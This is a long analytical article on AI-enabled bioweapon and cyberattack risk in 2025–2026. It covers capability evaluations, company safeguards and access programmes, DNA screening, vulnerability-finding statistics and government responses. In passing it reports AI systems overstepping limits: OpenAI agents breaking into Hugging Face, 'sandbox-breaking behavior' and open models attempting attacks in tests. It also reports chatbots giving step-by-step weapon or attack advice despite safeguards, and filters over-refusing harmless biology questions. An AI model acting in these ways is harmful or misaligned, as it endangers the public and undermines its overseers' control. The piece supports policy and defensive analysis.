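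As in hacking, few people have both the skill and the wish to do great harm. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will make the combination of skill and malice less rare by giving expertise to malicious people of average ability.

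In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera explains why help with one part of the work may not be enough. If a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. If AI made one step certain, that chance would rise only to 1.6%.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people get one try at each step. With three independent tries, the chance of passing a step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven rises to about 39%. Real attackers would fall somewhere between these two cases, because they can repeat laboratory work, as Active Site's participants did, but only if they notice that a step has failed. An adviser that is good at diagnosing failed experiments, which the Virology Capabilities Test measures, could therefore help more than estimated here.

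### Whether anyone has tried it with AI

No one is publicly known to have used AI to make a pathogen or carry out a biological attack in 2025 or 2026. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project by itself, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* noted in October 2026.

Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT* cites a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. The model gave some of them step-by-step answers. OpenAI employees thought a school biology student could have followed some of these answers, and outside experts found some alarmingly accurate. Mediafax's *WSJ* adds that OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the police, and that no federal law required it to. It was unclear whether the users wanted weapons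 or were testing the chatbot.

Indian authorities foiled a plot in November 2025 and later charged three men, whom they linked to Islamic State, with planning mass poisonings with ricin. The Indian Express' *NIA files chargesheet in Gujarat Ricin bioterror plot* (2026) mentions no use of AI. Ricin is also a toxin, not a new pathogen of the kind Altman described.

Experts who test chatbots for AI companies have received disturbing answers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and volunteered further ideas for an attack, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. The exchange shows that the safeguards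 failed, but nobody tried to carry out the advice, so it doesn't show whether the plans would have worked.

### Why the companies tightened their safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. The protections were meant for a model that could substantially help people with a basic technical education make or use biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

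OpenAI reasoned in much the same way. In July 2025, a month after warning about its coming models, it took the precaution of treating one of its products as High in biology. Google also strengthened its safeguards that year. These decisions show that the companies had lost confidence in their earlier evidence of safety, not that a novice could make a weapon. Active Site's trial had not yet finished when Anthropic and OpenAI acted.

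Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help based on published knowledge. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons and, according to hugobowne in *CB Threat Models*, requires a model to perform like a world-leading expert or a top research team. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2 because it made overly complicated plans and could not reliably tell workable ideas from unworkable ones. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and, in November 2026, about Mythos 5.2.

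This is the most direct published test of whether AI helps people make what Altman called "novel pathogens", and so far the answer is no. But that answer rests on few people's judgement. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. thezvi agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wanted Anthropic to say what result would have changed it. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra was for cybersecurity.

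Anthropic is much less reassuring about existing knowledge. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that the company found Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious person. The public Fable models therefore send most biology research questions to a less capable model. Researchers who want the full abilities must apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

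These filters also block harmless work. Anthropic narrowed them in August but still restricted virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. In testing, the change cut the number of biology questions passed to another model by about 85%. Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer questions than its predecessor in early use.

### Open models and models that design biology

Altman's argument was mainly about open-weight models, which have no such gatekeeper. A small comparison in September 2026 suggests that they are already close to closed models in everyday biology. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), two researchers asked several models about a method used in diagnosing infections. A molecular biologist scored the best answers from the open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 85%, and Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One harmless question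 and one judge are not enough to rank the models, but the refusal shows how safeguards may push legitimate researchers towards models with fewer safeguards.

Active Site's trial is indirect evidence of how much an open-weight model could help a terrorist, because its participants also used capable models without filters. An open-weight model no better than the models of mid-2025 would probably give a beginner the same modest help. If open-weight models trail the best models by four to seven months in biology, as they do in hacking, they have already passed that level. In that case, whether Altman's "not for much longer" is right depends on how much the 2026 models help, because anyone will soon be able to use open-weight equivalents.

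Besides chatbots, biologists use specialised design models, which learn from genetic sequences or molecular structures and propose new ones. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked and killed bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that a Californian laboratory has since given a patient a virus made with AI to attack antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

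This work comes closer to creating something "novel" than any chatbot test does. But bacteriophages are simple viruses that do not infect people, and the scientists who made them were experts with a laboratory. According to Conservative Free Press' *AI's Next Security Problem May Be Biological*, the US National Academies had concluded that no AI tool could yet design a completely new virus and that misuse would most likely cause local harm. The bacteriophages weaken the first conclusion somewhat, but they do not show that anyone can design a virus that causes a pandemic.

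Design models can be fairly small, so someone can adapt one with far less computing power than a frontier chatbot needs. Safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic would do little to control these models. For now, design models mostly help people who already know what to ask for and how to test the result. The greater danger may come from less skilled people using chatbots to learn how to use design models.

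### Screening, detection and protection

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. This defence works even if an AI model has no safeguards. Jason Gammack, who runs such a company, calls the present arrangement largely an honour system, and argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that skip the checks can win business from those that don't. The problem is real even though he would gain from rules that also bound his competitors.

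On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that a government institute has tested. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. Violators can lose their funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that it does not bind privately funded buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress would expand screening.

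*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening. A harder problem is that screening against a list of known threats may miss new designs. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could design DNA that would work or DNA that would escape screening, but could not reliably design DNA that would do both.

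Altman's case for resilience is strongest here, since a new pathogen would not be on any list and would have no vaccine. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, says its charitable foundation will favour defences that work regardless of the pathogen. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he names protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and earlier detection of outbreaks among them. Masks and clean air also protect people against ordinary diseases, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came.

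Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 to detect threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, mostly in credits for using their models, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that another £65 million will go to biological surveillance and to medicines and vaccines. None of this could do much against an attack in 2026, and vaccines also take time to test and manufacture even if AI speeds up their design.

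### Why the two warnings need different evidence

Companies and governments can correct their estimates of the cyber threat because attackers try constantly and often leave traces. They can compare one month with the next and see which defences fail. In biology they have almost no attempts to study. Two years without a major biological attack are weak evidence about the yearly risk, just as one year without a major cyberattack is. Two such years would be 96% likely if the yearly risk were 2%, and still 81% likely if it were 10%.

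Defenders also have different chances to stop or recover from the two kinds of attack. A worm can reach hundreds of thousands of computers in hours, but their owners can often restore them from backups. Making a pathogen takes long physical work, and the police or a supplier may notice something during that time. If an attacker succeeds, nobody can undo the deaths, and the culprit may be hard to identify. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, says investigators are still not fully ready to identify who is behind a biological attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

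Precautions against biological misuse are therefore reasonable on weaker evidence than a forecast about hacking would need. But precautions have also left some researchers' harmless questions unanswered, and until someone runs the experiment, "we can't rule it out" could justify almost any restriction. Repeating the Active Site trial with 2026 models, and with some trained biologists among the participants, would do more to test Altman's warning than another year without an attack.

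## What companies and governments did to prevent an attack

In the months after Altman called for a huge defensive effort, AI companies gave vetted defenders models that would do things the public versions refused. The defenders found well over 100,000 software flaws but fixed far fewer. Governments did less, and the United States had already weakened the agency that would normally have led its response.

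### How restricted access works

AI companies verify customers' identities and lines of work, then relax some safeguards for those who pass. They do this because a tester may need a real exploit to check whether a patch works, and that request can look identical to an attacker's.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses the web flaw React2Shell to illustrate the access levels offered in May. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered a program that checks for the flaw instead. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and built a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not attack a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a small group of defenders, also attacked a live target.

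OpenAI still blocked users with trusted access from using its models to steal passwords, spread malware or break into other people's systems. It had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. To prevent misuse, OpenAI relied on stricter identity checks and monitoring.

Anthropic thought its Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking to release publicly, so it restricted access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would get access. A week later OpenAI expanded its own programme. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) points out that, unlike Glasswing, it was also open to verified individuals. In June Anthropic added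 about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to Glasswing, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Quartz (2026) reports that they came from fields such as energy, water and health care, which had few members at first.

OpenAI's approach reached more defenders but also gave attackers more chances to pass an identity check or steal an approved account. Anthropic could watch a few dozen organisations more closely, but most of the people who needed help had to wait. Anthropic also had more reason for caution, since Mythos Preview was better at hacking in most tests.

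The two approaches have since become more alike. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a wider scheme that now has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the rules:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, two-factor authentication |
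| Red Team | Writing exploits and carrying out test attacks with the system owner's permission | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft controls and bank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | Review by Anthropic together with the US government |

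Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage under every tier. It aims to answer applications for the Defense tier in two days and the Red Team tier in two weeks, but demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Anthropic accepts an organisation's own word that it meets some of the security conditions.

Anthropic also began keeping most users' data for 30 days when it released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company did this because detecting misuse requires comparing activity over time and across accounts. An attacker might split a job into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. Some organisations are exempt and can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping their data.

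None of these checks apply to open-weight models, and the safeguards Moonshot built into Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests.

### More flaws than people could fix

By 22 May, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

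In October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own search of open-source code had found about 5,500 more. Over 33,000 of the total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* added that software makers had released more than 9,300 patches, about 7 for every 100 flaws. This ratio is only a rough measure of progress, since one patch can fix several flaws.

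Only 33 organisations supplied the partner figures, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because organisations that found many flaws may have been more willing to answer the survey. The partners' count is also hard for outsiders to check. It exceeds the 93,450 flaws added to the main public catalogue between January and early November 2026, so many of the partners' findings cannot have a public entry from this year. Some were probably in systems that only the partner uses.

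More is public about open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's models search the code, and outside security firms try to reproduce what they find. Anthropic then reports the confirmed flaws to the maintainers, although it sends some reports without this check. On 2 November Anthropic published these totals:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
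| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%) by May and 629 (12%) by November. But the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled over the same period, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The patches also protect only people who install them.

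People are now the main source of delay in fixing flaws. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. Customers of one Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks the results are much worse than Anthropic suggests. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reported 217 fixes. Anthropic's dashboard shows much faster progress, from 421 fixes to 629 over the same two months. Garrity is right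 that the two records do not match, but even by the higher count, seven in eight reported flaws remain unpatched.

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging to Anthropic's claims. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Totals based on Claude's ratings therefore probably exaggerate the danger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and so has its own interest in the subject, but anyone can check his figures against the ledger.

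### Helping the people who maintain shared code

On 22 June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, a programme meant to avoid overloading maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. They then use AI to look for flaws, check each finding by hand and write patches, which the maintainers can accept or reject. In the first week, the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). This approach needs many more skilled people per project than sending reports does, so it is harder to extend to thousands of projects.

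OpenAI's best evidence that a patch can stop attacks comes from Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. During safety tests, OpenAI staff used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before the contest. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw, and nobody at the contest broke into the browser. If OpenAI's account is right, several skilled teams were relying on the same flaw.

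In June, Anthropic also promised more help with fixing flaws, and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund that Anthropic announced in August for securing open-source software and critical infrastructure. But Anthropic's free OSS Scanner, introduced in October, sends findings that no human has checked to maintainers who sign up. Garrity found that curl's developers had rejected 19 of the 34 reports they had published, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine.

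From January 2027, Anthropic will give software maintainers 30 days, instead of 90, to fix the serious flaws it reports before it publishes them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so keeping them secret protects users for less time. It will allow longer for software that is hard to update, and will include a suggested patch where it can. A suggested patch helps maintainers who lack time to write a fix more than those who lack time to test one.

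### What governments did

CISA, the US agency that helps banks, utilities and other essential services defend themselves, has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. President Trump proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* also reports that CISA had no permanent director and had not replaced its chief AI officer. CISA later planned to hire more than 300 people.

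In April CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, though the NSA was using the model and a Commerce Department centre was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Companies often ask CISA which threats to deal with first, but it could not try the model they were worried about. Some experts doubted that CISA had been very effective even before its staff cuts, so keeping its old staff might not have solved the problem.

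The Trump administration took its most forceful step on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Officials feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. Two weeks later, they let a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

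The order showed that the government could cut off users' access to a closed American model within a day. The government cannot do this with open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released about two weeks after the dispute ended.

For other new models, the administration relies on a voluntary review. Companies may give officials access for up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI did this with Astra, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. The White House does not plan to publish the review framework, so outsiders will find it hard to tell what the reviewers test or whether a bad result would delay a release. Altman said he had expected Congress to pass basic rules after his 2023 testimony to lawmakers, but it had not.

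Outside the United States, the British government's AI Security Institute kept testing new models, and financial regulators monitored Mythos's findings. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and several Asian regulators among these regulators. At the request of the Bank of England's governor, Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for risks to the financial system. Regulators need this information because many banks use the same software.

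### The August letter and the organisations left behind

On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that defenders had only months to prepare for a wave of AI-enabled attacks. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they urged every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and treat the work as an emergency. They asked governments to pay for defences at essential services that could not afford them, and asked AI companies to provide models, money and practical help. They did not ask AI companies to delay dangerous models.

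Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) noted that the letter's signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. Some had already promised help elsewhere, but the letter provides no way to check whether they did more afterwards.

Its signatories at least acknowledged the most serious criticism of the access programmes, that small organisations get little from them. In April the retired general Timothy Haugh, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, predicted that AI-assisted attacks would hit poorly funded sectors hardest and that those sectors would need federal help, Axios reported. A small water company can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier, but it must first use two-factor authentication, which most businesses in the British survey cited by Murphy and Stone had not adopted. Even if a town qualifies, it may have nobody to use the model if its IT manager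 also has another job.

The companies reply that such organisations can benefit without joining. OpenAI works with security companies that can build its models into the products they sell, and a patch for Firefox protects everyone who updates the browser. This is a good answer for phones and browsers that update themselves, but a weaker one for a hospital that cannot install a patch without interrupting treatment, or for one whose attackers use a stolen password.

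Critics also object that the companies sell both the danger and the remedy. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model but only $4 million in donations to open-source groups. The credits pay for finding more flaws, but maintainers need paid time to deal with them. Once the credits run out, participants pay Anthropic to keep using the model. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust results it would not describe in detail.

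Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws because publishing them would help attackers. This is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the company's claims for months. Schneier went further and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The public tests partly support him, since Mythos's clearest lead was in writing exploits rather than finding flaws.

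Altman raised the objection himself at an Oracle event in late October, saying people might think, "you're creating the problem, now you're telling us we have to spend". Business Standard's *Altman urges firms to prioritise AI security over productivity gains* reports that Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, disagreed, saying that AI was revealing bugs that people had written over the past 50 years. He is right about where the bugs came from, but a company that makes exploits easier to write still adds to the danger. The older PHP weakness did little harm for years because nobody knew how to use it, and AI changed that.

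### How Altman's position changed

In April, Altman wanted companies, governments and open-source developers to use AI to secure their systems quickly. By early September, he was also talking about slowing down. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he said that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" and that he expected progress on safety to determine how fast companies like his could release them. He also said in the same article that things had gone "quite well so far". OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two months earlier.

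According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Altman told POLITICO in early October that he would not restrict access to AI even if doing so guaranteed that there would be no major hacks, fraud or other misuse. He expected wide access to do far more good than harm. He also rejected a future in which a single laboratory had the most powerful models and decided who could use them.

Altman made an exception for catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI, which he called unacceptable. It is unclear whether a world-shaking cyberattack would count as one. Another NotPetya would be a major hack but would fall well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Altman may therefore have included the kind of attack he discussed in April among the harms that society should accept in exchange for wide access to AI.

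After the PHP disclosure, Altman told students at Stanford's business school that he no longer believed people could simply patch every flaw, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. He was surprised by how little attention the problem was getting, and thought most leaders outside the security profession had moved on. At the Oracle event, he urged companies to prioritize protection against AI-enabled attacks over using AI to become more productive.

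As an alternative, Altman wants new services that constantly monitor the traffic reaching a company's systems and block attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Cloudflare's filters already do something similar for websites. A filter that detects an attack can protect thousands of sites at once while their owners wait for a patch. AI could help write new filtering rules within minutes of a flaw's discovery.

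This would have helped many website owners in October, but a filter can miss an attack that looks new or block legitimate visitors. It also offers little protection against someone who logs in with stolen credentials. Altman still thinks people have to find and fix flaws, so the filters would mostly give them more time.

Altman also told the Stanford students that he did not see how OpenAI could responsibly release its best internal model until companies had better defences. This partly conflicts with what he had told POLITICO, because holding back a model restricts access to it. He could reasonably accept a temporary delay while rejecting permanent restrictions, but for now it is mostly OpenAI that decides when defences are good enough.

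### Judging a warning that people acted on

If 2026 ends without a world-shaking attack, Altman's supporters and critics can still disagree about whether defenders prevented one or the danger was exaggerated. Attackers may also have held back for other reasons, such as fear of American retaliation. In April, Kevin Mandia expected attackers to have the advantage for a while, but thought this fear would probably keep them from seriously attacking essential services.

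Prevention makes a year without an attack even weaker evidence that the danger was overstated. Suppose that, without any defensive effort, the chance of an attack was 40% if the danger was real and 5% if it was overstated. Someone who initially thought these two cases equally likely would end a year without an attack about 61% confident that the danger was overstated. If defenders could cut the 40% chance to 20%, that person would end the same year only about 54% confident, up from 50% at the start.

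The year 2000 problem raised a similar question. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Countries that had prepared much less also had few failures, as sceptics pointed out, but those countries used some of the same software, which others had already corrected.

Comparing organisations that had early access to Mythos with those that did not has the same weakness, because a fix in shared software protects both groups. Mosk's study is still the best comparison available, but it found no fall in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. If defenders have prevented many attacks, that number should eventually fall.

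Garrity credits Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws. Attackers had exploited only two of them by early November, which he considers evidence that the danger was overstated. But a flaw that defenders find and patch first should go unexploited, so successful prevention would produce the same low figure. The flaws that remain unpatched are better evidence. In November Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days to deal with serious reports that had passed its old deadline, after which it will publish them. If attackers ignore the flaws still unpatched then, those flaws were probably less dangerous than Anthropic thought, but if attackers exploit them within days, finding and fixing the others early probably did prevent harm.

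Others have independently found some of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger. Garrity counted two such duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. Part of that jump may come from Anthropic updating the ledger in large batches. But if other researchers are finding the same flaws within months, attackers with similar models could find them too. The withdrawn Firefox entries are a small example of a patch stopping an attack that skilled people already had, although those people were competing for prizes and not trying to cause harm.

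Failed attacks on real targets would be even better evidence. The millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws are a poor measure, because many could not have worked even on an unprotected server. Companies that filter traffic could run a sample of blocked attacks against unpatched copies of their customers' systems to estimate how many break-ins they had prevented.
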